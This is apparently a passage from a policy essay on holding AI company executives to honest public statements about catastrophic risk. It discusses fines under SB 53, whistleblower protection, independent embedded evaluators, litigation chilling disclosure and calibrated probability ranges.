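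Even good whistleblower protection does little to deter lying if the fine is small. If protection raised the chance of exposing a lie from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine under SB 53 would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. The same increase in the chance of exposure could matter far more in a lawsuit by investors, where damages could be much larger.

Employees may also hold shares that would lose value if they spoke out. The embedded evaluators Amodei wants inside every leading lab would not have that conflict if someone other than the lab chose and paid them. They could compare an internal risk estimate with the published one within weeks, whereas outsiders waited decades for ExxonMobil's memos. They would need access to drafts and management discussions as well as models, and the right to report a discrepancy without the lab's permission. Anthropic's June plan to have evaluators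 assigned to labs would help keep them independent.

An evaluator could also survey several hundred employees confidentially and compare their median estimate with the chief executive's public one. A difference alone wouldn't prove that the executive was lying, but the survey could disprove a public claim by the executive that nobody at the company was seriously worried.

Executives might keep sensitive estimates out of their messages, but regulators could require a written estimate, with reasons, before each major training run or release. An executive could still give a false figure, but would have to persuade the colleagues who worked on the estimate to go along.

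### Would penalties make firms say less?

Penalties for false statements may lead firms to say less or to speak more vaguely. Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm, tell companies that in public statements "the safer course is to use plain, nontechnical language". In the Cruise case, investors could sue over the claim of "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not over the claim that the cars were "fully driverless", which the court thought investors would take to mean only that there was no safety driver. Courts also tend to dismiss general assurances about safety as puffery, meaning promotional talk that no reasonable investor relies on.

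By the same logic, an executive who says that AI carries "serious risks" is safer from lawsuits than one who gives a figure of 10%. Suppose giving an honest figure carries a 2% chance of a mistaken lawsuit that would cost the firm $5 million to fight. The firm can avoid that expected cost of $100,000 by saying nothing. Penalties could therefore silence honest speakers as well as liars, and the public would hear fewer warnings as well as less false reassurance.

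Regulators can limit this effect by making disclosure compulsory. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that fails to publish or send these summaries faces the same maximum fine as one that lies. But the act does not require developers to state a probability, so they can comply with vague language.

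American intelligence agencies partly remedy vagueness by tying verbal estimates to numerical ranges. In their analytic standards, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%, so an official who privately put the risk at 10% could not write "almost no chance" without misreporting his belief. A law could require firms and government agencies to choose a range for a defined event over a defined period and to give their reasons. It could also protect them if the estimate turned out to be wrong, as long as the estimate matched what they had written internally.

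*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* would object that these estimates are only guesses and that governments shouldn't base costly rules on them. That is a good reason not to set a compute limit by averaging the estimates, but a weaker reason not to collect them, because even a guess can differ from what the same person tells the public.
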